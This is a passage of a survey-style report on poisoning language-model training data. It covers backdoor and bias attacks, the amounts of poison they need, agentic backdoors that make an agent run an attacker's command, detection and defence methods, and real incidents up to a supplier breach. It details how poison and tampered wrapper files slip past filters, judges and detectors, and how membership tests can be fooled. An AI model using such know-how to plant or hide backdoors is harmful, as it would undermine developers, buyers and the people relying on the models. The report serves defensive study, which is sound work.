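An attacker who wants to make a model worse in general faces a different problem. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, pretrained pairs of language models that differed only in whether some of the data was corrupted. They then compared the perplexity that the two models assigned to clean text:

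Δ = (perplexity of poisoned model ÷ perplexity of clean model) − 1

The damage Δ followed a power law, Δ ≈ C × εᵃ, where ε is the poisoning rate and C and a are constants fitted to the results. Under this law, adding clean text protects the model by lowering ε, and the size of the benefit depends on a. Cutting the poisoning rate tenfold would reduce the damage to a hundredth if a were 2, but only to about a third if a were ½.

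Halder and colleagues prove that the exponent a should generally equal 2 if the quantity that training minimises depends smoothly on the poisoning rate. Their fitted values weren't whole numbers, and they varied with model size and the length of training. The researchers suggest this is because some of the useful information in language lies in rare, extreme examples. Discounting these examples during training reduces the influence of poison but loses information, and the best compromise produces a fractional exponent. They show this mathematically for a much simpler kind of model and offer it only as a hypothesis for language models.

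In a 2025 *Nature Medicine* study, Alber, Yang and colleagues simulated an attack on the Pile, a popular open dataset for pretraining, by planting AI-written medical misinformation in it. According to NYU Langone, the New York hospital system whose researchers ran the study, corrupting as little as 0.001% of the training data significantly increased the risk of medical harm. Popular open-source benchmarks for medical language models did not detect the poisoned models. AHRQ PSNet, a US government site on patient safety, gives a similar summary in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025) and warns that such models could endanger patients.

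Even 0.001% of the largest dataset that Souly and colleagues used would be 2.6 million tokens, about six times as much as 250 of their documents. The fixed-number result also may not carry over to medical claims. A false statement about a common drug has to compete with every accurate statement about it in the same dataset, so the amount of poison needed may well grow with the amount of good medical text. The backdoor experiments didn't test this, because their triggers had no such competition.

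### Fine-tuning on bought or downloaded data

An attacker who supplies or labels a fine-tuning dataset can be fairly sure that the buyer will train on the poison. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chatbot from Meta, on data that taught it to refuse harmful requests unless they came with a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples required. The researchers summarised the results with a fitted equation:

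S = 0.86 × n^(−0.86ᵏ)

Here S is the attack success rate, n is the size of the dataset and k is the number of poisoned examples. Solving for k shows that a dataset of 100,000 examples needs only about three more poisoned examples than one of 1,000 to reach the same success rate. Souly and colleagues caution that other equations could fit the same results, so this one shouldn't be trusted far outside the range they tested.

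They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public service. They needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to make the model answer in German more than 80% of the time after a trigger, whether the dataset contained 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. Ninety poisoned examples would be 0.18% of the hiring company's 50,000 purchased applications.

The number of poisoned examples an attacker needs is constant only while the training settings stay the same. With 1,000 examples, the number needed to pass 80% attack success rose from 20 to 90 as the researchers reduced the learning rate (the size of each update) by a factor of 16. The order of the data also mattered. When all the poisoned examples came at the start, the clean examples that followed mostly erased the backdoor. A seller can't control either setting, but most buyers shuffle their data, which helps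 the attacker.

In experiments that trained models to answer someone called Michael in German, *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) found that with 500 poisoned examples, adding clean data weakened the attack once the average batch contained less than one poisoned example. With 1,500 poisoned examples, the highest success rate in each run stayed between 42% and 62% even as the researchers added up to 400,000 clean examples. Too little clean data could also weaken the attack. When the researchers kept the dataset size fixed and raised the poisoned share, the success rate first rose and then fell.

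The model Qwen3-8B learned the behaviour from 500 poisoned examples mixed with 100,000 clean ones, but not from 400. It needed several times as many poisoned examples as GPT-3.5-turbo. The threshold varies with the model, the behaviour and the training settings, so a buyer can't treat 250, or any other published number, as a limit below which poison is harmless.

### Ten poisoned examples in a thousand

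Poisoned fine-tuning data can also work without a trigger. In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) studied attacks in which the model misbehaves whenever someone gives it a particular task. They fine-tuned 12 open models, with 2 to 32 billion parameters, on 1,000 harmless examples from 20 ordinary tasks plus 10 poisoned examples of one more task. In the main experiment, that task was writing a poem from a title, and the poisoned examples trained the model to include something the attacker had chosen, such as a year, an animal, a place or a person's name.

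The researchers tried 16 versions of the attack on each model. When each model was tested with the version that worked best against it, 11 of the 12 included the attacker's content in more than 70% of poems. The highest rate was 91.5%, and the exception, Mistral-7B, reached 57.1%. These are worst cases, chosen after the results were known. The average over all models and versions was 38.8% for poems, and 22.0% and 12.3% for two other writing tasks.

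The planted content rarely leaked into unrelated tasks, appearing in 0.47% of answers on average and in at most 6.6% for any one model and version. Scores on standard benchmarks differed from those of the original models by about one percentage point on average, so a company that checked its new model only on such benchmarks would have no reason to suspect poisoning.

Some models learned a general rule from the ten examples. In one version, the poison contained seven different years, but the models used 39 on average, and 82% of the years in their poems were not in the poison. But they mostly repeated the two or three people's names they had seen.

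The attack was much weaker with full fine-tuning, which updates all of a model's weights. Its average success rate was 4.7%, compared with 43.1% for LoRA, a very common method that uses less compute because it trains only a small set of additional weights. Sun and colleagues think LoRA concentrates the poison's influence. But they also used a learning rate ten times higher for LoRA, and Souly and colleagues had found that a higher learning rate makes poison more effective. The learning rate may explain as much of the gap as the method does, so a company shouldn't assume that full fine-tuning will protect it.

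*PoisonForge* doesn't settle whether the number or the percentage of poisoned examples matters more, because nearly all of its experiments used 10 poisoned examples among 1,000. Each model also trained on the data six times, and ten examples might have much less effect in a set of 50,000 used only once. The tasks were all creative writing, which offers many places to insert an extra word. Sun and colleagues did not test structured tasks, such as sorting job applications into two groups, where a model has no such freedom.

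### Whether later training removes the poison

A backdoor planted through pretraining data works only if it survives everything the developer later does to the model, and even training on ordinary clean data weakens some backdoors. When Souly and colleagues continued Pythia's pretraining without poison, the German backdoor slowly weakened. The rate depended on how they had mixed in the poison, but they found no clear pattern. In a Llama model trained on all its poisoned data first, fine-tuning on about 100,000 clean examples reduced the attack success rate to nearly zero.

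Souly and colleagues also imitated safety training by teaching poisoned models to answer German questions in English. This almost eliminated the backdoor in Pythia. In GPT-3.5-turbo, 50 to 100 such examples greatly weakened it, reducing its success rate to below 30%. The test favours the defender because the researchers knew which behaviour to remove. A developer who didn't know that a backdoor involved switching languages would be unlikely to assemble those examples.

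Safety training routinely targets backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests, which may be why this kind tends to disappear. It was the only kind that did not last in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports a similar result for fine-tuning. Poisoning 90 of the 4,500 examples (2%) that taught a model to refuse gave an attack success rate above 90%, but later preference training on clean data deactivated the backdoor.

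The most worrying evidence on whether backdoors survive later training concerns AI agents, which carry out actions as well as producing text. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, up to 0.1% of which were poisoned. The poison was meant to plant a backdoor that would make the finished agent run a command chosen by the attacker. They then turned the models into agents that operate a computer by typing commands, using three stages of clean training: instruction training, preference training and reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and is rewarded for success.

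The researchers gave each agent 32 attempts at every test request and counted the attack as successful if any attempt included the command. The table shows the results for the more effective of two ways of writing the poison, at a poisoning rate of 0.1%.

| Model size (parameters) | Trigger that can occur naturally in a user's request | Unusual trigger that the attacker must insert |
| --- | --- | --- |
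| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Allowing 32 attempts makes the attack look more reliable than it is on a single try. If each attempt had an independent 8% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 32 would be about 93%. Hu and colleagues defend the measure by arguing that a deployed agent meets the trigger many times and the attacker needs to succeed only once, which is reasonable for an attack that takes over a computer. On ordinary test requests without the trigger, the poisoned agents almost never produced the command.

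These results weaken the objection that pretraining poison can teach only trivial behaviours such as gibberish. They are less informative about how much poison is needed. Most of the experiments used 100 million tokens of poison, far more than 250 documents contain. The 4-billion-parameter model still ran the command in some tests when the rate was 0.0005%, or 500,000 tokens, which is close to the amount in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. But models of all three sizes trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so this experiment, like Zhang and colleagues', can't separate the effect of the amount of poison from the effect of its percentage.

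The studies also disagree on whether larger models are safer. Hu and colleagues found that larger models were easier to poison, and Sun and colleagues found no clear relationship with size. Graf and colleagues found that instruction training removed more of a planted preference from larger models than from smaller ones. All three results could be correct, because the behaviours studied were so different. None of the models in these three studies had more than 32 billion parameters.

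Clean training can even make a hidden backdoor work. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, the attack rarely succeeded right after pretraining, because the models had not yet learned the format in which an agent receives requests and issues commands. Instruction training taught them the format, and the attack's success rate on the 4-billion-parameter model with the natural trigger rose to 92.0%. Preference training and reinforcement learning then left that rate almost unchanged. A company that tests a downloaded pretrained model before fine-tuning it could therefore miss a backdoor that its own clean data will later make usable.

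## Tests of whether a buyer can detect poisoned data

The hiring company described earlier can search the 50,000 applications it bought for poisoned records before training, train in a way that limits the influence of any one record, or examine the finished model. Researchers have tested all three defenses against poison they made themselves. The false-alarm rate matters as much as the catch rate, because most of the data and models a company receives are presumably clean.

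### Searching a dataset for unusual words

A simple filter counts words. The buyer takes a trusted dataset of similar kind and size and computes, for each word w,

ratio(w) = (times w appears in the delivered data) ÷ (times w appears in the trusted data)

A word missing from the trusted data counts as appearing once, which avoids dividing by zero. The filter flags every record containing a word whose ratio exceeds a chosen threshold. If an attacker has put the same odd word into 500 applications, that word will have a very high ratio.

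The threshold also determines how many honest records the filter flags. If it flags 5% of them, the company would get about 2,500 false alarms from 50,000 honest applications, many of them from people who mention a new employer or a new piece of software. If 500 applications were poisoned and the filter caught them all, recruiters would still have to read almost 3,000 applications to find them.

This kind of filter works well on crude poison. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tested one on a published backdoor that inserts a made-up word, and the filter caught every poisoned example without flagging a clean one. A language model acting as a judge also caught them all, but it flagged 6% of the other examples because they contained unrelated bad behaviour.

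Poison that reads like ordinary data is much harder to find. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a test with 100 poisoned examples among 5,040 harmless ones from a mathematics dataset. The researchers tried a language-model judge and several configurations of three programs that look for unusual text. Most configurations found none of the poison.

### Phantom Transfer and answers that look harmless

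Draganov and colleagues tested a harder case, in which no single record is objectionable. They told a "teacher" model to be brief and to feel warmly about a target (Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom), then had it answer the 52,000 everyday requests in Alpaca, an open fine-tuning dataset. They deleted the answers that referred to the target or showed any detectable fondness for it. The remaining answers looked like ordinary short replies, such as a temperature conversion. Models fine-tuned on them still came to favour the target, even when the teacher came from a different developer. The researchers suspect that language models learn similar associations between wording and subject during pretraining, but they haven't identified the features responsible.

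To measure the attack's success, they asked each model 50 versions of "name your favourite" and counted how often it named the target. Models trained on clean answers almost never did. The table shows the results for data written by Google's Gemma-3, after the strongest version of each defence. The word filter compared the data with clean answers from the same teacher, the judge was given a full description of the attack and its target, and in the last column another model rewrote every answer. Removing a random 10% of the data serves as the no-defence baseline.

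| Fine-tuned model | Target | Random 10% removed | Word-frequency filter | Language-model judge | Paraphrasing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | Catholicism | 64% | 80% | 66% | 44% |
| GPT-4.1 | Reagan | 80% | 88% | 64% | 60% |
| GPT-4.1 | Stalin | 33% | 20% | 22% | 8% |
| GPT-4.1 | United Kingdom | 50% | 52% | 56% | 44% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Catholicism | 66% | 68% | 46% | 32% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Reagan | 78% | 84% | 68% | 24% |
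| GPT-4.1 mini | Stalin | 59% | 57% | 55% | 22% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | United Kingdom | 36% | 34% | 32% | 52% |

Neither the word filter nor the judge flagged more than 6% of any poisoned dataset. Less informed versions had flagged 3.6% and 7.8% of a clean dataset, respectively, so a flag gave the buyer almost no evidence of poisoning. The judge failed partly because the researchers had already used the same model to screen the poisoned answers, so a different judge might do better.

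Paraphrasing reduced the attack's success in seven of the eight cases. Draganov and colleagues call the reductions from paraphrasing and the judge marginal. That seems to understate a drop from 78% to 24%, though 24% is still high for a dataset that has supposedly been cleaned. Small differences in the table may be noise, since each figure comes from only 50 questions.

The researchers tried five more filters on the data for GPT-4.1 mini. Four convert each example into a list of numbers and look for suspicious clusters or outliers. After these filters, the attacks still succeeded 30% to 82% of the time. The fifth was a classifier trained on real samples of the poison, which an ordinary buyer wouldn't have. It reduced the Stalin attack's success rate to zero but left the other three attacks at 34% to 56%.

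The attack was weak on some targets even without a defence. GPT-4.1 failed to teach fondness for Stalin, possibly because it wouldn't adopt the persona. Gemma-4 named Reagan only 6% of the time, while Qwen3 named him 96% of the time but named Catholicism only 12%. In a separate test with 30 public figures, the researchers could not reliably predict which figures would work as targets.

In the main experiments, every example came from the biased teacher. In tests that mixed in clean examples, the attack's success depended on the share of poisoned examples, so 2,000 in 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 in 10,000. In pretraining, by contrast, a roughly constant number of poisoned documents, about 250, was enough to create a backdoor. Phantom Transfer is therefore a danger mainly when a supplier writes most of a dataset, as a seller of model-generated text does, and much less when a stranger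 plants a few pages.

The attack also worked better with open-ended requests than with narrow ones. It may not work on a file of applications labelled "suitable" or "unsuitable", because such labels leave little room for a teacher model's bias to show, but Draganov and colleagues didn't test this. They also didn't formally test whether human readers could spot a pattern that the filters missed.

### Training many models and counting votes

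A buyer who can't find the poison can still limit what it does. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, gave a method with a mathematical guarantee:

1. Split the training data into k separate parts. A fixed formula assigns each record using only that record's contents, so an attacker can't move one record by adding another.
2. Train one model on each part, with settings that would give exactly the same model if the company repeated the training.
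3. Show each new case to all k models and take the most common answer.

An inserted record goes into one part, so it can affect one model and change at most one vote. For a choice between two answers, the number of inserted or deleted records that cannot change the result is

⌊(winner's votes − loser's votes − t) ÷ 2⌋

where t is 1 if the loser would win a tie and 0 if it wouldn't. The brackets mean rounding down.

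Suppose 600 models judge an applicant suitable and 300 judge the applicant unsuitable. At worst, each poisoned record moves one vote from the first group to the second, which narrows the gap by two. After 149 records, the vote is 451 to 449 and the result is unchanged. One more could produce a tie at 450, which might be resolved in the attacker's favor, so the guarantee covers 149 records. Altering an existing record counts as two changes, because the old version may leave one part of the data while the new version enters another. The guarantee therefore covers only 74 altered records.

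This holds for any poison, including kinds not yet invented. But an attacker who controls 1% of the 50,000 purchased applications has 500 records, well over the limit. With 900 models, each learns from only about 56 applications. Levine and Feizi's results on three image datasets show how training on such small parts affects accuracy. The fourth column gives the number of insertions or deletions at which half the test images were still guaranteed to be classified correctly.

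| Images | Models | Training images per model | Changes tolerated for half the test images | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Handwritten digits | 1,200 | 50 | 448 | 77.0% | 95.9% |
| Handwritten digits | 3,000 | 20 | 509 | 49.5% | 93.4% |
| Traffic signs | 50 | about 780 | 20 | 73.9% | 89.2% |
| Traffic signs | 100 | about 390 | 4 | 35.6% | 55.9% |
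| Everyday objects | 50 | 1,000 | 9 | 56.4% | 70.2% |
| Everyday objects | 250 | 200 | 5 | 35.2% | 55.7% |
| Everyday objects | 1,000 | 50 | none | 23.2% | 44.5% |

Models can learn to recognize digits from a few dozen examples. On harder images, adding models made each one perform so poorly that the guarantee weakened.

The method does much better when the attacker can change only labels, because every model can then learn general features from all the images without their labels and take labels only from its own part of the data. With 1,000 models, the vote on images of everyday objects was 89.0% accurate, and for half the test images it tolerated 392 changed training labels. That version could suit a company that trusts the text of its applications but not the contractor who labelled them.

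The company can't tell from the vote whether anyone has poisoned its data. Models trained on clean data also give different answers for borderline applicants, so treating every close vote as a sign of tampering would produce many false alarms. The guarantee ensures only that the poison didn't change an answer, which may still be wrong.

This defense is impractical for large language models. The guarantee covers at most half as many insertions as there are models, so protecting an answer from 250 planted documents takes at least 500 models in complete agreement. Dividing the 260 billion tokens in Souly and colleagues' largest training run among 500 models would leave each with 520 million. By the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model with 26 million parameters, while the model in that run had 13 billion. Training every model on the full text would multiply the training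 computation by 500 and void the guarantee, because one planted document would then reach every model. The company would also have to run 500 models for every answer, and models that write free text rarely produce identical sentences that can be counted as votes.

### Searching a finished model for its trigger

A buyer who receives only a finished model has no dataset to filter or divide. TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme, set out to address this problem (final report by Reese and colleagues). From 2020, it paid research teams to build programs that inspect a model and estimate the probability that it contains a backdoor. Its testers trained 19,264 models for this work, about half of them with backdoors, covering images, text, game-playing and cybersecurity.

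NIST let the teams study some of these models but kept others secret. Each team submitted its detector as a sealed software package, which NIST ran on the secret models with no internet connection. This prevented people from examining the secret models by hand and made it harder to tune a detector to the answers.

Some detectors learned from examples of clean and backdoored models to look for statistical oddities in a model's weights. This was fast but worked less well on large models. The more successful approach, trigger inversion, tries to reconstruct the trigger. For an image classifier, the detector picks one possible answer, such as "speed limit", and takes clean images from other classes. It adjusts a small pattern until adding it to those images makes the model answer "speed limit" as often as possible. It then repeats the search for other answers. If a small pattern reliably forces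 any one answer, the detector reports a likely backdoor.

The standard score was the AUC, the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Reese and colleagues list 17 test rounds in which trigger inversion performed acceptably. The best score in each round was at least 0.9 in 15 of them and fell as low as 0.71 in a round that used models that detect malicious network traffic.

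False alarms were a problem throughout the programme. A small pattern can also fool a clean model that has learned an accidental shortcut or was badly trained, and the detector cannot directly distinguish these flaws from sabotage. The problem would be worse for buyers, because half the test models had backdoors and presumably far fewer models on sale do. If one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, a detector that catches 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones will raise about 110 false alarms for each backdoored model it finds.

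### Where the detectors stopped working

Reese and colleagues found that adapting a detector to a new field, such as from images to text, took considerable work. Detectors also had trouble within a field. The testers ran the detectors submitted in each of three successive image classification rounds on the models from the other two. Several detectors that did well in their own round did poorly in the others, and none from the middle round worked well on the last round's models. One team's detectors did become more general over the rounds.

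In a 2024 round of tests on language models, four teams' detectors achieved an AUC of 1. However, the test set contained only 12 models, their triggers and responses were fixed strings of text, and every backdoor had to work more than 95% of the time. When the testers tried the same four detectors on models with less reliable backdoors, the scores varied widely and the worst fell to roughly the level of guessing. In an earlier round on question answering, though, weaker backdoors made little difference to detection, with a median drop in AUC below 0.05.

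This matters for purchased fine-tuning data because much of the poison described so far works less than 95% of the time. Sun and colleagues' attacks, for instance, failed more often than they worked and had no trigger to reconstruct. Reese and colleagues conclude that the number of possible inputs and the subtlety of newer triggers make traditional detection infeasible for today's largest language models, though the largest model they tested had 9 billion parameters.

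A buyer who finds a backdoor may still be unable to remove it. The programme scored each repair as the fraction of the attack's success it eliminated times the fraction of normal performance it preserved. A perfect repair scores 1, and the best entry on a leaderboard for language models scored 0.52.

Questioning a model trained on the data can reveal poisoning, but it can also miss it or raise false alarms. Draganov and colleagues asked models trained on pro-Reagan data about their preferences and used another language model to judge the answers. The judge flagged the poisoned model in every test, but it also flagged a clean model in 30% of tests. The method worked much less well when the preference appeared only after a trigger. Petri, an automated auditing tool in which one model questions another, barely distinguished either kind of poisoned model from the clean one.

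### Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

A company that does its own fine-tuning has a copy of the model from before the suspect data went in, which most TrojAI detectors lacked. Reese and colleagues note that detection is much easier when the inspector can examine what changed from a known starting model.

*Localize-and-Detect* (2026) uses this advantage in two stages. The audit first runs both versions on a range of tasks and ranks the tasks by how much the next-word probabilities changed. It then samples answers on the top-ranked tasks and looks for content that recurs in the new model's answers but not in the old one's. The paper reports tests on 216 models poisoned with Sun and colleagues' method. Useful fine-tuning also changes a model's answers, so a large change is only a reason to look closer. For example, a company that trained its model to end every letter with the firm's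 name would also see that name recur.

*CANARY* (Parekh, 2026) compared the internal activity of two versions of a model instead of their answers. It ran the same prompts through both, broke the difference into separate features and discarded those that reflected only writing style. With 1% of the fine-tuning data poisoned, this method achieved an AUC of 1.000 across four model designs and raised no false alarms on harmless fine-tuning. Methods that used only the models' answers detected nothing until the poisoned share passed 7.5%.

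This is the most encouraging result for buyers of fine-tuning data, though TrojAI's detectors also had perfect scores before they were tested on weaker backdoors. It is little help to a company worried that the model it downloaded already contained a backdoor, because the backdoor would be present both before and after fine-tuning, and comparing the two versions may show no difference.

### Tampering outside the data and the weights

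Even a reliable scan of the model would leave part of the delivered package unchecked. A language model usually comes with settings files and a wrapper, which is a script that formats requests and tidies up answers. In *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026) tested an attack that alters only these files. A hidden instruction in the wrapper takes effect only when the settings file contains matching values, so neither file looks suspicious alone. Despite its name, the attack isn't data poisoning, because it leaves the training data and weights unchanged.

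The researchers used harmless changes, such as adding a banner to the answer. In the main test of defences on five models, the change appeared in 91% to 100% of answers. It still appeared in 68% to 82% of answers after a scan of the settings, a scan of the wrapper, a filter on generated text, or digital signatures covering only the model and software packages.

Those reductions probably overstate how well the defences work. The attack succeeded only 75% to 82% of the time against signatures that didn't cover the altered files, even though such signatures can't stop it. Arif and colleagues attribute rates below 100% partly to how each task displayed and processed the answers, which may also explain some of the drop in the other tests. Signing every file in the package blocks later tampering with the wrapper or settings, as long as the signed version was clean.

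### Investigating after something goes wrong

Suppose the hiring model starts favouring one college, and the company suspects that training on a particular document caused this. The company can search for the document if it has the training data. But if it downloaded a pretrained model and suspects the document was in the pretraining text, it may have only the model to examine.

Researchers have developed membership tests, which estimate whether a model was trained on a given document. A language model usually predicts text it was trained on slightly better than other text, so a test scores how well the model predicts the document and classifies it as training data if the score passes a threshold. Some tests compare the score with another model's to account for text that is easy for any model to predict. Because near-copies are common, many researchers now count a document as present if the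 training data contained a sufficiently similar text, such as one that shares a run of seven tokens with it.

Mangaokar, Hooda and colleagues (2025) showed in *What Really is a Member?* that an attacker can cause wrong results in tests of whether a model was trained on a particular document. To hide a document's presence, the attacker replaces a similar text in the training data with one that still counts as similar but barely affects the test score. To make an absent document seem present, the attacker plants texts that fall just outside the definition of similar but affect the model much as the document itself would. In the experiments, one replacement was enough to hide a document, and the researchers used ten planted texts to make an absent document seem present.

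One study fine-tuned models with up to 12 billion parameters on about 100,000 texts and tried five tests of whether a document was in the training data. Without poisoning, the tests were only slightly better than guessing, with AUCs between 0.51 and 0.65. After poisoning, the AUC of the best test on one dataset, using the seven-token definition, fell from 0.647 to 0.089, which means the test usually rated absent documents as more likely to be present than documents that were in the data.

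A better test won't necessarily detect poisoned data. Mangaokar and colleagues prove that a test's advantage over guessing on clean data plus its advantage on poisoned data can't exceed an error term. This term measures how imperfectly the planted texts imitate the ones they stand in for. If the imitation is nearly perfect, the sum can't be much above zero, so a test that does much better than guessing on clean data must do much worse than guessing on poisoned data.

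A method that pools evidence from many documents to test a whole dataset also failed. Before the attack, it correctly identified the training data, with a p-value of 0.007 (a low value indicates that the model trained on the data). After the attack, it missed the training data (p = 0.999) and wrongly identified data the model had not trained on as training data (p < 0.001).

A company should be wary of blaming or clearing a supplier based on a membership test. An attacker could use one to frame an honest supplier, or to make it seem that a developer never trained on the minority-group data it claims to have used. Records of the training data, made at the time of training, are better evidence. The attacker must choose the target document in advance, and Mangaokar and colleagues tested the attack only on fine-tuning. They left out pretraining, where buyers most need such a test, because it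 would have required too much computing.

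## Poisoning attempts and supplier compromises outside the laboratory

Researchers made all the poisoned models described so far. Outside the laboratory, activists have tried to spoil training data, propagandists have filled the web with articles, and thieves have broken into a data supplier. Confirming that an incident poisoned a commercial model requires evidence that someone altered data, that a company trained on it, and that the model behaved differently as a result. None of the cases in the table has evidence of all three.

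| Case | What the perpetrators altered | Did it reach training? | Did anyone measure an effect on a trained model? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Poison Fountain, a campaign against AI crawlers (2026) | Text that websites serve to crawlers | Unknown | No |
| False news of a president's death, spread from Reddit (2026) | Web pages | Unknown | No, and the false answer probably came from a web search |
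| Pravda network of pro-Russian sites | Web pages, by the million | Unknown | Only in chatbots that could also search the web |
| NullBulge, malicious code in AI software (2024) | Software | No sign of it | No |
| Mercor, a supplier of training data (2026) | Software that Mercor used | No reports of altered data | No |

### Faulty code for AI crawlers

*Engineers Deploy "Poison Fountain" That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) describes Poison Fountain, which began in January 2026. The organisers provide links that website owners can hide in their pages, and a crawler that follows one receives computer code full of logic errors. The organisers say they want to damage machine intelligence, which they regard as a threat to the human species. One of them told the news site *The Register* that the members work for major US AI companies.

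At the launch, nobody knew how many websites would join or whether AI companies could filter out the code. The campaign has a harder task than someone planting a backdoor because it aims to make models worse in general. Halder and colleagues found that this kind of damage depends on the poisoned share of the data, so a few hundred bad files would achieve little. The organisers would need to supply a noticeable share of all the code a company collects, much of which already contains honest mistakes. They have also publicised the project, so companies know to look for it.

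Counting the crawlers that follow the links wouldn't show how much of the code was used in training, because a company may discard a file after downloading it, and only the company knows which files it kept.

Some websites plant text for crawlers without intending to poison training data. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, sends AI crawlers to machine-generated decoy pages. *AI Data Poisoning* (Schneier on Security, 2025) quotes a news report that says the pages are unrelated to the site being crawled, but that Cloudflare bases them on real scientific facts to avoid spreading misinformation. It is unproven whether this prevents misinformation. AI crawlers make more than 50 billion requests a day to Cloudflare's network, so diverting even a small fraction of them could add a lot of artificial text to the data companies collect.

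### A false death in a search engine's summary

Also in January 2026, users of the discussion site Reddit created r/poisonai, where members post absurd falsehoods in the hope that AI systems will repeat them. It had about 45,000 subscribers by the summer, according to Tom's Guide's *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies*. One story was that Donald Trump had died of rabies on 7 June after Vice President JD Vance infected him. The site WKNA49 News then published it as fact.

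By 25 June, the search engine DuckDuckGo was showing users the false claim that Trump was dead. The claim came from Search Assist, a feature that puts a short AI-written summary above the search results. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* (2026) lists the two sources the summary cited, the WKNA49 article and an unrelated ABC News report. DuckDuckGo said that someone had "deliberately tricked" the feature, and corrected the answer.

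Many accounts called this data poisoning. Gray (2026) wrote in *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* that DuckDuckGo's model had "absorbed and regurgitated" the claim. The OECD's *DuckDuckGo AI Spreads False Trump Death Story After Reddit Data Poisoning* (2026), an AI-written entry in an international register of incidents, attributes the error to "poisoned training or input data". Poisoned training data and poisoned input data are different problems, because a false page found by a search leaves the model unchanged.

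The evidence favours web search over model training as the source of the answer. DuckDuckGo explains on its help pages that Search Assist scans the web, writes an answer from what it finds and links to one or two sources. Only 18 days passed between the supposed death and the first reports of the answer, which is very little time for a developer to collect new text, train a model on it and release the result. Dellinger (2026), in *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI, Mistakenly Claims Trump Died*, also lists several models from other companies that DuckDuckGo's AI services use, including Claude 4.5 Haiku and gpt-oss-120b. Both came out in 2025, before r/poisonai existed.

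The quick correction is weaker evidence, because DuckDuckGo could have blocked the answer whatever its cause. A better test would be to ask the same model the same question with web search turned off. If the model still gave the false date of death, it had probably learned that date in training. Neither Dellinger nor Gray reports that anyone tried this.

The posts could still enter the training data of later models, but that data would also contain a large amount of accurate text about the president, who remained in the news, and articles debunking the hoax.

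False web pages can quickly change search-based answers. Schneier on Security's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a journalist who spent 20 minutes writing a web page that ranked him first among technology journalists at eating hot dogs. Within 24 hours, leading chatbots were repeating the claim. Despite the post's title, a change that fast is much more likely to come from search than from training.

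OECD's *AI-Driven Spam Campaigns Manipulate Reddit to Influence Chatbot Outputs* (2026) describes marketing agencies flooding a Reddit forum about health experiments with promotional posts. In 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search*, researcher Triedman explains that a snippet of 11 to 15 words can be particularly effective at influencing a language model if it closely resembles the user's question. These campaigns matter to companies that train on web text even if the target is search, because any posts that moderators miss will still be online for the next crawl.

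### The dispute over the Pravda network

Researchers have disagreed about the roles of training and search in a more serious case, the Pravda network. Its roughly 150 websites republish pro-Russian material in many languages. In early 2025, the American Sunlight Project, a US group that studies disinformation, estimated that the network published at least 3.6 million articles a year. Few people seemed to read the articles, so the project suggested that the network might be publishing them for AI crawlers.

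NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten chatbots in March 2025 on 15 false claims that the network had spread. For each claim, it used one neutral prompt, one that assumed the claim was true, and one that asked for help spreading it. The chatbots repeated the false claims in about a third of their 450 answers, and 56 answers linked to the network's articles.

An answer that links to one of these articles most likely came from a search, but one without a link could have come from either search or training. The model could also have picked up the claim from the original source instead of the network, which mostly copies Russian state media and posts from the messaging service Telegram.

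*LLMs Grooming or Data Voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) found that chatbots repeated false claims much less often than NewsGuard had reported. The four chatbots tested repeated them in 5% of answers and referred to the network's sites in 8%. The paper concluded that chatbots cite these sites mainly when a search finds little else, because reliable publications have barely covered the subject. NewsGuard's figure may be higher partly because two-thirds of its prompts were leading or hostile.

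Neither study shows whether the network has affected training, because both tested finished products that could search the web. A proper test would compare two models that differed only in whether their training data included the network's articles. The number of articles doesn't show an effect either, because false claims about the war in Ukraine compete with accurate reporting in the training data, while a backdoor's trigger has no such competition. Developers also commonly remove duplicate text before training, which would eliminate many of the network's copies.

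### Malicious software in AI repositories

In 2024, someone using the name NullBulge put malicious code into software on GitHub and Hugging Face, two sites where AI developers share their work. The affected software included an add-on for a popular image-generation tool. In July, the security company SentinelOne reported that the code stole information from the computers of people who installed it. NullBulge claimed to be protecting artists from AI, but SentinelOne thought the real motive was money. In 2025, a California man who had used the name agreed to plead guilty to hacking a Disney employee. The employee had installed a program that was supposed to make AI art, and the man used the access this gave him to take about 1.1 terabytes of Disney's data.

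NullBulge altered software, and there is no sign that any model learned from altered data as a result. Avoiding every poisoned dataset would not have protected a company's passwords from the add-on. News reports often describe attacks like this as poisoning because the attacker contaminates something that other people download.

### Stolen data and altered data at Mercor

Mercor pays doctors, lawyers, engineers and other experts to produce training data for AI companies. It is the clearest confirmed example from 2026 of a security breach at this kind of supplier, and the breach began several steps away from Mercor itself:

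1. Attackers compromised Trivy, a program that scans software for security problems.
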